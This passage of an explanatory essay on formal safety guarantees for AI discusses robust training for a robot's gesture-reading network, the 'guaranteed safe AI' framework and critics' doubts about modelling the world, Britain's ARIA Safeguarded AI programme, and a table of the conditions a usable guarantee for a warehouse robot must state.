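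Lechner and colleagues trained a second network, without a certificate, to read the operator's gestures from a camera, using images altered to mislead it. As they raised the permitted change per pixel from zero to one and then two steps of brightness, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.4 to 92.8 and then 71.9 per cent. Two misread gestures affected the robot at zero steps, two at one step and 18 at two steps, where they occurred in all seven scenarios.

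These experiments are better evidence than the accompanying theorem, which concludes that robust training tends to cause errors outside the region covered by the rule. The theorem compares errors inside and outside that region for a single network, but showing that robust training caused the errors requires a comparison with an ordinarily trained network, which the experiments make.

For this rule, robust training was also unnecessary. A line of ordinary code could block every forward command when a front reading is below 20 centimetres, which would give the same guarantee and leave the network's other decisions unchanged. Robust training is more useful when a simple program can't recognise the dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian in a camera image.

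The study dates from 2021 and used few networks, so its exact figures may not apply to current robots. However, the trade-off persists in image classifiers, as seen in the provably robust networks in the 2026 verification competition's report. Murray's CIFAR-10 classifier was also trained for robustness, yet attacks changed its answer on at least a third of the test images at a Euclidean radius of only 0.141.

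### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want formal guarantees for the most capable AI systems as well. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

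Under the definition, the verifier may prove that a violation never occurs, bound its probability, or give an estimate that approaches a valid bound as computing power increases.

The case for this approach starts with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Any statistical assurance weakens when an opponent can adapt to the assessment. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

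Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Engineers know how loads act on a bridge, but they have no comparable theory of how a crowd, a market or a criminal will respond to an AI system. Uncertainty about the model also limits any numerical guarantee. The probability of harm is at most the proven bound plus the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. If the proven bound is one in a million but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, the overall bound is about 1 per cent, and a stronger proof would barely improve it.

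Supporters can answer that a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification and may overestimate the range of possible outcomes. For example, a car's world model doesn't need to predict what a pedestrian will do if it allows for movement in any direction at up to 3 metres per second.

The drawback is excessive caution. After two seconds, that pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres, so the car could hardly drive past a busy pavement. For some harms, nobody knows how to set a useful limit. For instance, it is hard to bound what a person might do after a long conversation with a persuasive agent.

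The critics' objection is therefore stronger for general-purpose agents than for systems with a narrow job and measurable effects. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which makes any fixed model harder to justify for such systems.

The main public effort to develop the approach is the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where the framework's first author worked. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme has £59 million, and nine teams are developing quantitative guarantees for particular sectors. One Oxford team plans to analyse automated business processes with PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic models. Another wants to use learning agents to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries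 on the power grid. A lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such agents.

Both projects avoid the hardest modelling problems because their domains are narrow. The April 2025 announcement describes plans for benchmarks and software but no certified system. On a much smaller scale, Baheri and Wei's shield for a simulated file system already has all three components. An engineer could list every possible outcome in that file system, which nobody can do for a city or an economy.

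### What a usable claim must state

Operators can rely on a guarantee only if they know its conditions and can tell when one of them fails. The table shows what a claim about a warehouse robot might include.

| Part of the claim | Example | Check in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Task family | Deliveries of boxes up to 10 kg on the ground floor | Reject all other orders |
| Perturbation class | Each position reading is wrong by at most 0.2 m | Compare two independent sensors |
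| Performance measure | The robot touches nobody and delivers within ten minutes | Record contacts and delivery times |
| Confidence | At most one failure per 1,000 trips, with 95% confidence | Investigate if four of 1,000 trips fail |
| Model assumptions | The robot can always brake within 1 m | Measure the braking distance every day |
| Deployed program | The verified weights, in single precision, on a named chip | Compare the weights and test outputs after every update |

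Some of these checks can detect only certain violations. The robot can't tell from a position reading how wrong the reading is. Two sensors that are each accurate to 0.2 metres along a corridor can differ by at most 0.4 metres, so a larger difference proves that at least one has exceeded its limit, but if both drift in the same direction they may still agree. Counting failures takes many trips to reveal a problem. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the probability of four or more failures in 1,000 trips is about 2 per cent, so that many failures would be good evidence against the claimed rate, but the robot may have hit four people by then.

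The claim must also specify what the robot does when a check fails. Stopping may be safe in an empty aisle but dangerous in front of a fire exit. The fallback therefore needs its own guarantee, under conditions that still hold after the failure.
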